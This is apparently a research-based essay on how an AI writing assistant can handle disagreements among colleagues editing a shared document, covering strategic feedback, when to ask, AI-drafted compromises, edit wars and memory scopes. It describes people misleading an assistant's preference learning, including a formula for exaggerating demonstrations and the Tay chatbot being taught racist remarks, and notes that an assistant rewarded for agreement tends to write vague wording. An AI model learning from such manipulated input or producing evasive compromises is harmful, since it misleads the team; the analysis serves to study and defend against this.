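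Gibbard extended the theorem to procedures that use chance in 1978. He showed that any such procedure that leaves no room for strategy is a lottery over two kinds of procedure. In the first kind, a single person chooses from a fixed set of options, which may themselves be lotteries. In the second, only two outcomes are possible. The team could therefore draw a name and let that person choose the opening, or narrow the choice to two openings and vote. The vote leaves no room for strategy only if people can't influence which two openings are on the list.

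The theorem applies to an assistant that learns from everyone's edits just as it does to a ballot. It still applies if a more capable model tries to infer what people really want, because the model's inferences are part of the procedure and people can act to influence them. However, the theorem doesn't show that manipulation is frequent or easy. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may have less reason to manipulate a rule if they don't know how others will vote or which rule applies, though a designer often can't count on their ignorance. Relying on it would be unwise in a shared document, where Ben can read Ana's edits before he makes his own.

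### Assistance games with several people

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a way around Gibbard's theorem in machines that learn by watching people. They started with the assistance game, where one person knows what they want, a robot doesn't, and both receive the person's payoff. Because the payoff is shared, the person has good reason to teach the robot honestly. The paper extends the game to several people with different payoffs. The robot tries to maximise the sum of those payoffs, while each person cares only about their own. Ben's payoff then differs from the assistant's objective, so he may gain by teaching it something false. Principals in the common-agency model pay their agent, but nobody pays the assistant, so Ben can influence it only through what it infers about him.

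The version they studied most closely has two stages. People first do some work and receive a payoff from it. The robot watches, infers what each person wants, and then acts to maximise their total payoff.

If people don't care about the payoff from their own work, Gibbard's theorem applies in full. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper with the same main title, worked out how to mislead one widely used family of learning methods. These methods look at measurable features of what people did and make the robot's behaviour match the average. With *N* people, someone whose ideal value of a feature is *x* should aim for

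*N × x − (the sum of what the others demonstrated)*

Suppose the assistant averages the lengths that three people demonstrate. If Ben wants 200 words and the other two demonstrate 80 and 120, he should demonstrate 3 × 200 − 80 − 120 = 400 words to get his way. A computer can quickly find the best lie in more complicated tasks too, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the assistant from this kind of manipulation.

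### When lying costs more than it gains

People usually do care about their own work, and misleading the assistant means doing that work in a way they like less. Suppose Chloe writes several short texts of her own before the assistant writes one for the team, and the assistant takes the style she uses most as her favourite. A text in her real favourite style is worth 10 to her, and one in any other style is worth at most 8. To mislead the assistant, she has to write at least half of her texts in styles she likes less, losing at least 2 each time. With 12 texts, she loses at least 12, while the assistant's one text can't gain her more than 10. The first of the two papers proves in general that the more work people do for themselves, the fewer misleading strategies are worth considering.

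The second paper calls an arrangement "collegial" when people get a large enough share of their payoff through their own actions. A person who demonstrates *d* expects

*β × R(d) + E[R(what the assistant does after seeing everyone's demonstrations)]*

where *R* is the person's payoff and *E* an average over chance. The number *β* measures how much they care about the direct results of their own work compared with the assistant's. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, the theorem is that every mechanism is free of strategic incentives when *β* is greater than *M*.

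Suppose there is a single choice, *M* is 10 and *β* is 11. Acting against your own interest loses at least one point, which counts as 11, and nothing the assistant does can be worth more than 10, so the loss outweighs any possible gain. If payoffs don't have to be whole numbers, *β* must exceed *M* divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. With *M* still at 10 and a gap of 4, any *β* over 2.5 is enough.

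This condition is very demanding. It makes honesty the best policy under every mechanism, even badly designed ones, because the assistant's decision matters too little to be worth lying about. In the researchers' simulation of people moving around a grid, this happened only when *β* was above 100.

A smaller *β* can still help. Suppose Ana values her own opening at 0.5, Ben's at 0.4 and Chloe's at 0.1, and the assistant uses the opening with the most votes, breaking ties at random. If the others vote for their own openings, an honest vote from Ana produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for Ben's opening gets her 0.4, so she gains by lying. Now suppose she must also use the opening she votes for in her own announcement, which matters to her as much as the team's (*β* = 1). Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by being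 honest. Fickinger and colleagues considered all the ways a person could divide one point among three options, and calculated that the share of these in which the person could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth when *β* rises from 0 to 1.

Even when people are completely honest, their own work reveals only their favourite options. In an example from the same paper, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it for themselves. The researchers suggest letting each person choose repeatedly and rewarding each choice only the first time, so that people work down their lists. This might suit a robot with a few buttons, but Chloe is unlikely to write the same email in her second- and third-favourite styles so that the assistant can learn her ranking.

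### Is a shared document collegial?

Most corrections in a shared document are far from collegial. Ben can type "make this 400 words" in a few seconds without spoiling any of his own work. Exaggerating through a direct edit used to be harder because he had to write the extra words himself, but now an assistant can write them for him.

Exaggerating can still hurt Ben's reputation, because his name is in the version history and colleagues who notice that he always asks for double may stop taking him seriously. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues similarly argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That is plausible for racist remarks, which can get people into trouble at work, but asking for a longer summary doesn't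 carry that risk.

It is much harder to mislead the assistant with one's own writing than with exaggerated corrections. If Chloe emails customers under her own name, she has to spend time on the email and deal with the replies, so she would be foolish to write it badly just to influence the assistant. A section she writes in the shared announcement is weaker evidence of her preferences, since Ana may rewrite it and all three share the credit or blame.

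People also have more reason to mislead an assistant the longer it applies what it learns from them. If it applies what it learns from Ana's vote to 20 later announcements, her own announcement counts for only a twentieth as much in comparison, and *β* falls from 1 to 0.05. By lying, she then gains about 1.3 over the 20 announcements and still loses only 0.1.

### Learning from what people write for themselves

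A designer could have the assistant learn a person's tastes mainly from text they wrote for their own purposes, and give less weight to their corrections of other people's text. Suppose the summaries in Ben's own product notes are 180 to 210 words long. If he asks for a 400-word summary in the shared announcement, the assistant should ask what the extra words are for instead of recording that he likes 400-word summaries. He may have a good reason, such as a new regulation.

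The approach works much better for matters of taste than for matters of expertise. Ben may never write an announcement, and his most valuable contribution is correcting other people's. If he has the right to decide legal wording, the assistant should follow his corrections to it even if he writes little himself. The purpose of the text also matters, because a lawyer's contracts are poor evidence of how he thinks a launch announcement should read.

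People who knew the assistant was learning from their own texts could also write them to influence it, but they would have to live with the results. A bigger worry is that colleagues who write a lot would leave far more evidence than those who mostly review, so the assistant should still count each person once.

For the current document, simpler precautions are often enough. The assistant can set a length at the median of the requests and decide on a single phrase by a yes-or-no vote. It should also avoid treating the size of a request as a measure of how strongly someone feels, because that rewards Ben for asking for 400.

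### Training a model on feedback that may be strategic

Developers who pool many people's comparisons to train a model face the same problem on a larger scale. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that pooled training can amount to a Borda count, which can give people who understand how it works a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example of five copywriters, Ben's opening beat Ana's by seven points to six, although three of the five liked Ana's best. If two of those three had pretended to like Ben's least, Ana's would have won by six points to five.

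Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the damage can be much worse than one wrong winner. They studied methods that score a text as a weighted sum of its features. In the worst case, a single strategic person can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about.

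Making the method strategyproof can also leave the group worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's results to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for *k* people can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable average payoff. Suppose Ben decides alone and values one opening at 10 and another at 9.9, while Ana and Chloe each value the first at 0 and the second at 10. Ben picks the first, which gives the three of them a total of 10, although the second would have given them 29.9. This is the worst case, and a team whose members want similar things would lose much less.

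Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result:

1. It estimates from each person's comparisons how much weight they give each feature, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature across people.
3. It chooses the behaviour with the best guaranteed result, allowing for the uncertainty in those medians.

The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. But the result approaches the best possible average only if the number of people grows too, so this guarantee offers little to a team of three. The proof also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which a document can easily prevent, as the example of the 100 lines shows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents another compromise, which limits how much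 a group can gain by misreporting. The group's best strategy is still to name its true first choice.

Yes-or-no votes avoid exaggeration more completely. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that settling each question by its own vote is strategyproof if a person's payoffs from separate questions add up. People can't exaggerate how much they care because the method ignores it, which is also its weakness. Deciding questions by drawing a name is also strategyproof, but in theory the loss from doing so has no upper limit. When the researchers applied it to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and moral dilemmas, it lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit.

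### Do people really exaggerate?

People in laboratory experiments exaggerate when averaging rewards it. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 people, mostly students, vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The researchers gave each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's decision came to it. When votes were averaged, only 6% were honest. When participants didn't know one another's ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding the few cases in which honesty was the best strategy.

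Under a median rule with scaling, like the one in the example of the 100 lines, 19% of votes were honest. This is surprisingly low, since most participants had nothing to gain by lying, and none of those who could have gained found out how. Many seem to have misreported because it made no difference, and some wrote afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others". The median rule still gave participants about 18% more on average. A team that adopts it can expect better decisions, but shouldn't assume that the requests are sincere enough to learn from.

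*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides the best evidence that people change their behaviour to influence an AI. In five studies, participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People who knew their choices would train an AI gave up money to make it fairer, Government Technology reported. They kept playing that way two or three days later, after learning they were no longer training it.

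This is awkward for the collegial approach, because these people accepted a cost to shape what the AI learned. But they seem to have been trying to make it fairer, not to get their own way against colleagues. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the situation may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Feedback can also look strategic when it isn't. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog after seeing examples of how well it already behaved. They tended to reward an action if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish the same action if it had behaved better. Ben may likewise ask for 400 words because the draft has only 80 and he wants to make it clear that it should be longer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,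 argue that people often have no settled opinion to report. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

There is little evidence about teams, because none of these studies observed colleagues exaggerating their edits to a shared assistant, and the laboratory results come from strangers who were paid to get their way. A team can look for signs of exaggeration by comparing what people ask for in documents they control with what they ask for after a colleague has asked for the opposite. If Ben wants about 200 words when he works alone and 400 whenever Ana has edited first, he is either exaggerating or reacting to her draft. In both cases, the length he asks for when working alone is the better guide to what he wants.

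## When to ask, when to show both versions, and when to draft a compromise

If Ben asks for a 400-word summary and the assistant suspects he wants 200, it can ask him. But every question interrupts somebody, and people tire of interruptions quickly, as Lehmann's groups did when unrequested comments piled up beside their text. So the assistant needs a way to tell which conflicts are worth asking about.

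### What a question costs

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out how software can make this choice. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability, *p*, that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected value of acting is

*p × (value of acting if they want it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if they don't)*

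and the values of asking and of doing nothing are worked out in the same way. A question wastes a little time if the person does want the appointment, but it's less annoying than an appointment they don't want. LookOut therefore did nothing when *p* was low, acted when it was high, and asked in between. The cut-off points could move. Someone deep in another task would mind an unwanted appointment more, so LookOut needed to be surer before acting.

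A simpler version will do for most document conflicts. The assistant should ask when

*chance of choosing wrongly × cost of undoing the choice > cost of asking*

Suppose a wrong choice takes 20 minutes to undo, and answering a question takes Ben and Chloe two minutes each. If the assistant has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, acting without asking loses 6 minutes on average and asking takes 4, so it should ask. At 10%, the average loss is 2 minutes, so it should act and flag the choice. The break-even point is 20%, or 10% if the assistant only has to ask one person, which is a practical reason to record who decides what.

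Estimates of the chance of error shouldn't rely only on the model's confidence. In the invented test of Ana's assistant, 18 of 80 replies to conflicting requests were wrong, an expected loss of 4.5 minutes each, so the assistant should ask just about every time. Preparing each edit twice, with the requests in opposite orders, would avoid most of those questions. When the two results agreed, they were wrong in 2 of 26 pairs, an expected loss of 1.5 minutes. When they differed, choosing between them would be wrong half the time, an expected loss of 10 minutes.

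The calculation holds only if the answer settles the matter. If it does so half the time, a question that could have saved 6 minutes saves 3 on average and is no longer worth spending 4 minutes on. It helps to ask something that can be answered in a word, such as "Can we say 'twice as fast as our last model'?", because an open question like "What do you think of this sentence?" is likely to start another discussion.

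Timing also matters, since Horvitz found that people wanted time to read an email before accepting help with it, and more time for longer emails. If nobody answered LookOut's question, it apologised and disappeared, but a document has to contain some wording while a question is unanswered. When the assistant asks, it should therefore say which version will stand if nobody replies by a given time.

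### Mistakes that nobody undoes

The cost of undoing a mistake matters only if somebody notices it. Let *d* be the chance that a colleague catches the mistake before publication, *U* the cost of undoing it and *H* the cost if nobody catches it. The expected loss is then

*p × [d × U + (1 − d) × H]*

Suppose the assistant thinks there's a 10% chance that keeping "the fastest on the market" is a mistake. If it is, there's a 90% chance that colleagues would catch it and spend 20 minutes on it, and a 10% chance that they would miss it and the company would spend about 2,000 minutes, roughly four working days, dealing with complaints. The expected loss from keeping the phrase without asking is 0.1 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000), or nearly 22 minutes, and asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were only 2%. If the assistant left out the time spent on complaints, the expected loss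 would be under 2 minutes, and it would keep the phrase without asking.

The rule also adds together different people's time. If Ana saves 6 minutes and Ben and Chloe spend a total of 4, the team saves 2 minutes, but Ben and Chloe may not consider that a gain, especially if Ana makes most of the requests.

An assistant can also do part of a task, rather than asking first or doing all of it. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. In the announcement, the assistant could fix the spelling, move the legal conditions and leave the disputed sentence alone.

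### Five ways to show a conflict

The format the assistant chooses affects who settles a disagreement. Here are five ways it could respond when Ana asks it to tidy up a document in which Ben and Chloe disagree about the speed claim.

| Form | What people can see of the conflict | Who ends up deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Nothing, unless they open the version history | The assistant |
| Tracked suggestion | A proposed change, but not that two colleagues disagree about it | Whoever accepts or rejects it first |
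| Comment | Both views, if the comment describes them fairly | Nobody yet, so the current wording stays |
| Two versions side by side | Both wordings, ideally with names and reasons | Whoever picks one, unless the team has agreed on a procedure |
| Question to a named person | Everything for that person, and for the others only if the question is public | The named person |

A silent edit is fine for fixing a double space. A tracked suggestion can hide a dispute almost as well as a silent edit can, despite looking more open, because it shows the change without showing that other people wanted something else.

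Showing two versions side by side works well for the openings, which are hard to judge from a description. The assistant should show alternatives only for the disputed passage. Whole documents would be unmanageable, since three separate disputes with two options each make eight possible announcements. Ink & Switch built a prototype in which writers could work on separate branches of a document and merge them later. Merging a branch made a batch of changes feel finished, but each branch had its own timeline, so the writers couldn't easily see how the branches were related.

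For a question of fact, it probably helps to ask in public. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision with one correct answer. Each person knew some facts the others didn't, and each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. In some groups, an AI model that wasn't given the facts monitored the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a neglected option. It posted only if it scored the intervention above 70 out of 100 for helpfulness and nobody else had posted while it was writing.

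Without the model, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 56.5% did, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. Groups that received public messages shared an average of 2.3 of their private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unassisted groups. Groups that received private messages shared 1.9, but that difference from unassisted groups could be due to chance. If the assistant asks about the speed claim where everyone can see it, Chloe may mention the engineer's test that Ben has never heard of. However, the groups in the study were strangers who shared a bonus for getting the answer right, so nobody had a reason to withhold information.

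Passing on a junior colleague's objection as the assistant's own can backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups, each with three people playing seniors and one playing a junior. When an AI reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, the juniors felt less safe speaking up than they did with no AI. Seniors tended to dismiss the messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments instead of speaking for them. If an intern's objection is based on a test report, the assistant should therefore pass on the report itself instead of paraphrasing her objection, because a report is harder to ignore than a chatbot's opinion.

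### When one person approves the edit

Suppose the assistant suggests deleting "the fastest on the market", and Ana accepts this along with eleven other suggestions, perhaps thinking it's a matter of style. Chloe later finds the phrase gone and sees Ana's name on the deletion in the version history. The approval step worked as designed, but by accepting the suggestion, Ana settled an argument between two people who weren't there.

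If Ana's request named only Ben, she may not have seen Chloe's view. Vargas says Gemini can also group everyone's comments by theme. The assistant should check for opposing comments on the same passage no matter how the request is worded.

The suggestion could then have a short label, such as "Ben wants this out and Chloe wants it in. Accepting removes it." If Ana has the right to decide, her click is enough. If Ben does, the suggestion should go to him. If nobody has that right, Ana's click is only one of three opinions, so the assistant could make the edit but leave the discussion open until Chloe has seen it.

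Ana has a deadline, and most teams would rather have a finished announcement than everyone's consent to every small edit. The label is therefore enough for wording that is easy to change. The extra step is worthwhile only when the rule for asking would have justified a question.

### Compromises drafted by AI

The assistant could also write a third version that everyone can accept. Much of the research on this began with *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick et al., 2022). Each member of a group of four or five people in Britain wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements for the group. A second model, trained on people's ratings, predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest predicted average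 agreement. On questions that had split the group, everyone agreed at least somewhat with one of the system's statements in 40.8% of cases.

The researchers sometimes left out one or two people's opinions without telling them. Those people agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, though they thought it was almost as well written. If the assistant drafts a compromise from Ben's comments alone, Chloe may find that it is well written but doesn't represent her.

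One published example also shows how a statement can sound more balanced than it is. Two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted them lowered to cut pollution and deaths. The model wrote that "speed limits are currently appropriate", then added that drivers should learn more about fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement includes the third person's reasons but gives the other two people's conclusion.

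Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the method into a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in rounds:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. The system drafts statements and holds a simulated election, using its predictions of how each person would rank them. It repeats this to produce several winners.
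3. People rank those winners, and each person writes a criticism of the group's favourite.
4. The system revises the statement, and people rank the new versions.

In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator and competed with the machine for a bonus. People preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, though people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

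In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The majority's lead over the minority on a question also grew by about eight percentage points, meaning that people had moved towards a common position. Just reading one another's opinions had no such effect. People converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation rather than from AI.

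The researchers also estimated how much the statements drew on the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the split groups on average and had 29% of the influence on first drafts. After the criticisms, their influence rose to 36%.

That's an average, however. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the machine's voting rule can still let a slim majority override everyone else in a particular case. They would give each group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the people all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to a statement, that statement can't win. A team of three could use a simple version in which the assistant writes twelve drafts of the opening and each person strikes out their three least favourite, leaving at least three. Nobody gets a text they hate, provided that the twelve drafts weren't slanted to begin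 with.

Other critics doubt that discussion should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a discussion. The Habermas Machine deliberately removes those relationships by having people write to the system and never to each other.

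Later studies have mixed or preliminary results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to divide money among charities rated their satisfaction at 4.5 on average both with and without an AI facilitator. In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), people strongly preferred compromises written to show equal empathy for both sides. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) comes closest to a shared document, though all its writers were simulated. Its system represents texts as points in space and repeatedly proposes a text between two groups' versions, closer to the larger group's, until a majority supports one.

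### Colleagues who have to publish one text

Colleagues writing an announcement need stronger agreement than people discussing politics in an experiment. Participants in the experiments didn't have to defend a statement after endorsing it. Ben may have to defend the announcement to a regulator, so it isn't enough for him to "somewhat agree" with it. A group can also mention its disagreements in a political statement, but colleagues can't tell customers in an announcement that two of its three authors think the product is the fastest.

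Facts matter more, too. The Habermas Machine doesn't check them, so if everybody in the group is misinformed, its statement will be as well.

A round also took about 15 minutes per question, or 45 minutes in total for three people. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI speeds up the mediator's work but doesn't reduce the reading and writing for everyone else. By the rule for asking, 45 minutes is far too much for a choice with an expected loss of 6, but it might be reasonable for the opening paragraph of an important launch.

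What probably does carry over is the procedure of private opinions, a draft, criticism and a revision, which resembles what careful editors already do. The groups were also about the size of a small team. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest using such systems to negotiate the text of a document, but they call this more speculative than their other proposals. They also say that the output should be a proposal for people to approve or reject. I would expect the method to do best on questions of emphasis and tone, where nobody has a duty to refuse. — 

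### Wording that postpones the decision

Suppose Ana wants to offer refunds for 30 days and Ben wants 14. An assistant could draft a compromise: "Refunds are available for 21 days." "Refunds are available within a reasonable period" may look like a compromise too, but it leaves the number undecided, so someone in customer service will have to choose one when the first customer complains. An assistant rewarded for agreement is likely to write the vague version, because Ana and Ben can both accept it while expecting different things.

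"Among the fastest on the market" is a similar case. Chloe keeps the word she likes and Ben gets a weaker claim, but the company still needs evidence for that claim, and nobody has agreed to find any.

The assistant can test whether Ana and Ben have agreed by asking each of them separately what the sentence commits the company to. If Ana answers 30 days and Ben answers 14, they haven't agreed. The assistant could also check whether two employees following the sentence might treat the same customer differently.

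Vague wording is sometimes right. If nobody knows the release date yet, "later this year" is honest. The team should choose such wording deliberately and record who will settle the date and by when. Tessler and colleagues describe a useful format for this record, in which the group states what it agrees and disagrees on. The record belongs in a comment beside the announcement, visible to the next editor but not to customers.

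### How Wikipedia handles edit wars

Wikipedia has dealt with this kind of dispute for over two decades with little hierarchy. Almost anyone can edit most articles, and anyone can revert (undo) an edit. Administrators can block people and lock pages, but they have no extra say over what an article contains.

When somebody reverts an edit on Wikipedia, the two editors are expected to take the disagreement to the article's talk page, a separate page for discussion. The three-revert rule forbids an editor from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, with exceptions such as obvious vandalism. Reverts of different passages all count toward the limit, and administrators can block people for edit warring even if they stay under it. If the discussion fails, the editors can invite outsiders to comment. An uninvolved editor may then sum up the result, giving more weight to good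 arguments than to the number of people on each side.

Discussion doesn't always settle a conflict. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) found in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* that a few editors do most of the fighting in edit wars. Some disputes ended in consensus, while others showed no sign of compromise. Waiting for Ben and Chloe to tire of the argument is therefore unreliable.

Software can keep reversing edits for much longer than people can. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) found that bots editing Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010 often undid one another's edits, sometimes for years. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined these cases later in 2017 and concluded that most were routine maintenance, such as bots updating links after people had renamed a page. Counting reversals can therefore make routine maintenance look like conflict.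 Still, a bot that follows its instructions can make the same edit repeatedly without checking why it keeps being needed.

### When the assistant should stop

An assistant can get into the same position when Ben asks it to delete "the fastest on the market", Chloe asks it to restore the phrase, and Ben asks it to delete the phrase again. Each request is reasonable by itself. Each edit takes seconds to undo, so an assistant following the simple rule for asking would make every edit without checking first.

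The calculation has to include the later reversals. If each change has a chance *r* of being reversed, the expected number of further reversals is

*r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)*

Suppose people spend one minute noticing and complaining about each reversal. The expected total is about seven seconds at *r* = 10%, 4 minutes at 80% (as long as it takes to ask Ben and Chloe), and 19 minutes at 95%. When Chloe first asks for the phrase back, she may not know that Ben removed it, so *r* could be moderate. Once Ben has seen her restore it and asked for the deletion again, both know what the other wants and neither has changed their mind. The assistant should then assume that *r* is close to 1 and stop editing the phrase.

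This gives a stricter rule than Wikipedia's:

1. Count reversals by passage, whoever asks and whichever agent makes the edit. Changing "fastest" to "quickest" counts as restoring the claim.
2. At the first reversal, tell the person who made the earlier change and why. Carry out the request if they still want it and a mistake would do little harm.
3. At the second reversal, leave the text alone. Put both people's reasons in one comment and send it to whoever has the right to decide, or hold a vote if nobody does.
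4. Reopen the question only for new evidence, or if the person who decided it had no right to.

Wikipedia's limit of three reverts a day applies to each editor, so two people can make six reverts in a day without breaking it. An assistant that counted each person's requests separately would have the same weakness. A daily limit also misses a slow dispute in which each side reverts once a week, so the assistant should keep its count for as long as the document exists.

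Some version has to stay on the page while the team decides. Keeping the latest one would reward whoever asked last, so the assistant should keep the version that would do less damage if somebody published it by accident. It should leave the speed claim out, for example, and keep a refund condition that Chloe wants to cut. For text this risky, the assistant should stop at the first reversal. Keeping the safer version lets Ben, who usually wants it, win by not replying, so the comment needs a deadline, after which Ana decides without him. If the question is a legal one that only Ben can settle, she should ask him directly instead.

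## What the assistant should remember, and for whom

Suppose Ben has ruled out "the fastest on the market", Ana has chosen "twice as fast as our last model" from the wordings he allows, and the announcement has gone out. That settles the sentence, but the assistant still has to decide what to learn from it. Ben's deletion fits at least four lessons:

- The company never publishes a superlative it can't prove.
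- Ben dislikes boasting, so texts written for him should be modest.
- This launch can't claim to be the fastest, because nobody has produced a test.
- There is nothing to learn beyond that one sentence.

All four lessons lead to the same announcement, but they differ next month, when Chloe asks for an advertisement calling another product "the lightest in its class". Under the first, the assistant should ask her for proof, and under the other three it should write what she asked for.

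When nobody has given a reason for a correction, it is safer for the assistant to guess that the correction applies narrowly. If that guess is wrong, Ben has to make the same correction again, which is annoying but easy to notice. Applying it too widely would tone down Chloe's advertisement, and she may never find out why. Legal rules are an exception because missing one could put the company in court, so the assistant should ask Ben how widely his ruling applies.

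### Four scopes for a memory entry

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a memory system from AWS that chooses whether each entry applies to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. An "agent" here is a particular language model running in a particular piece of software, and each person may use several.

| Scope | Who gets the entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
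| Pair | One user working with one agent | A user wants short replies from an agent that tends to ramble |
| User | One user, with any agent | A user's preferred document format |
| Agent | Anyone using that agent | A mistake the agent often makes with a tool |
| Global | Everyone | A fault in a widely used program |

Write *G(e)* for the user–agent pairs for which entry *e* is valid, and *D(e)* for the pairs that can receive it without learning anything private. The entry's audience must satisfy

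*Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)*

A lesson may be useful to everybody and still be too private to share. MIXUA tries to respect both limits in five steps:

1. After each task, a language model splits the record into a shareable part, such as how to fix a bug, and a personal part, such as who the user is and how they like things done. It leaves out passwords and identity numbers altogether.
2. Two separate writers turn these parts into entries. The one that sees personal material can write only to that user's own scopes, so the system doesn't depend on a model labelling its own notes correctly.
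3. Each entry contains the situation it applies to, the lesson, and where the lesson came from.
4. A periodic review reads the whole store, widens or narrows the scope of entries, and merges duplicates. It keeps a "do" and a "don't" about the same tool apart, and it can't move a personal entry into a scope that other users read.
5. Before a new task, the system retrieves the entries whose situations resemble it most, up to a fixed amount of text for each scope.

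The researchers tested MIXUA with five simulated users and seven agents, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Each agent also had to write a short document after each task, and each user had four preferences about it: the filename, the date format, the order of the sections and one kind of formatting to avoid. The users stated these only in the first of three rounds. The table gives the share of tasks passed in the last round and the share of preferences met once the users had stopped stating them.

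| Memory | Tasks passed | Preferences kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 11% |
| Pair only | 77.6% | 80% |
| User only | 80.4% | 37% |
| Agent only | 78.6% | 12% |
| Global only | 85.5% | 11% |
| All four scopes, with review | 89.8% | 89% |

The global memory was good at tasks but kept no more preferences than an agent with no memory, partly because it received only the shareable material. Even when it received the personal material too, it kept only 15% of preferences.

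Crowding probably explains most of the rest. The system could retrieve at most 40,000 characters per scope, and the global memory filled that space, largely with advice about tasks. With four scopes, programming tips from strangers don't take space from a user's date format. The pair memory used only about 23,000 characters, so it still had room for preferences. In a longer test with less space, the pair memory's retention fell from 87% to 44% over eight rounds, and Wang and colleagues suspect that accumulated task notes crowded out the preferences.

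In their other experiments, lessons about tasks helped whoever received them, while preferences helped only their owner. MIXUA without review passed 15.3 percentage points more tasks than an agent with no memory. Removing the global scope cut this gain to 9.0 points, and removing the user scope cut retention of preferences from 90% to 81%. When the researchers froze the memory and showed agents one scope at a time, agents kept about 10% of preferences with the global entries and up to 91% with the user entries. Giving agents another user's personal entries left their success at tasks about the same but reduced retention to between 21% and 33%.

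Removing the pair or agent scope made little difference in the main test, so the researchers built situations that needed them. In one, users asked a single agent to keep details of their work to itself. Those details appeared in the memory shown to the users' other agents in 95% of cases without the pair scope and 22% with it. The pair scope is also useful for exceptions. One simulated user wanted the same filename and sections from every agent but a different date format from each. MIXUA stored the shared preferences under the user and the date formats under the pairs.

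MIXUA gained more than the global memory did (13.1 points against 11.5), and the amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because a limit of 10,000 characters per scope meant that MIXUA gave agents less than 60% as much. The review's contribution is less certain. It raised the pass rate from 88.1% to 89.8%, about as much as results varied between runs, but it clearly helped a second version of the system, whose retention rose from 80% to 86%.

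MIXUA costs $3.43 per task, compared with $0.30 for no memory. In a single run with 100 users, it also lost its advantage at tasks, passing 78.1% of them compared with 79.4% for the global memory, though it still kept 78% of the preferences that users had stated at the start. For Ana's team, the more serious problem is that MIXUA has no scope between one user and everyone. A rule about the team's announcements would apply to too few people if it were stored under Ben's name, and to too many if it were stored in the global memory.

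### Sharing experience without sharing taste

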